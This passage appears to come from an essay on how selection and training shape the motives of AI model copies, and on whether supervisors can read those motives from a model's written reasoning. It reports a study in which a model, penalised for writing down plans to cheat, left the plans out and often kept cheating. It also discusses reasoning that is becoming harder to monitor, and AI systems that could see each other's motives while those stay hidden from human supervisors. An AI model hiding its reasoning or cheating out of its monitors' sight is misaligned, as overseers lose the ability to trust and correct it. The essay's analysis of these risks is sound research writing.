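Selection does not necessarily give these copies logarithmic caution towards shared risks. The derivation of such caution assumes that losses reduce the number of parents for the next generation, but a developer can restore any number of copies from one file. Shared fate matters more if one scandal leads the developer to withdraw the model everywhere. If a million copies each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing such a scandal in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per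 cent. Competition would then favour models whose worst behaviour is extremely rare, even if their average performance is slightly lower.

Developers may be able to see motives that others can't, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. But training can create the same problem of mimics as natural selection, because it can act on the written reasoning as well as on the motive. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, it learned to leave out the plans and often went on cheating.

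In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor. If that trend continues, supervisors will learn less about a model's motives before they decide whether to keep it, and will have to rely more on its behavior. Other AI systems might not face the same difficulty. Conitzer notes that researchers have already studied agents that can read each other's code, and a system with access to a copy of another could run it to see how it would respond. The results for visible motives might then describe how AI systems treat one another, even if those motives stayed hidden from the people supervising them.
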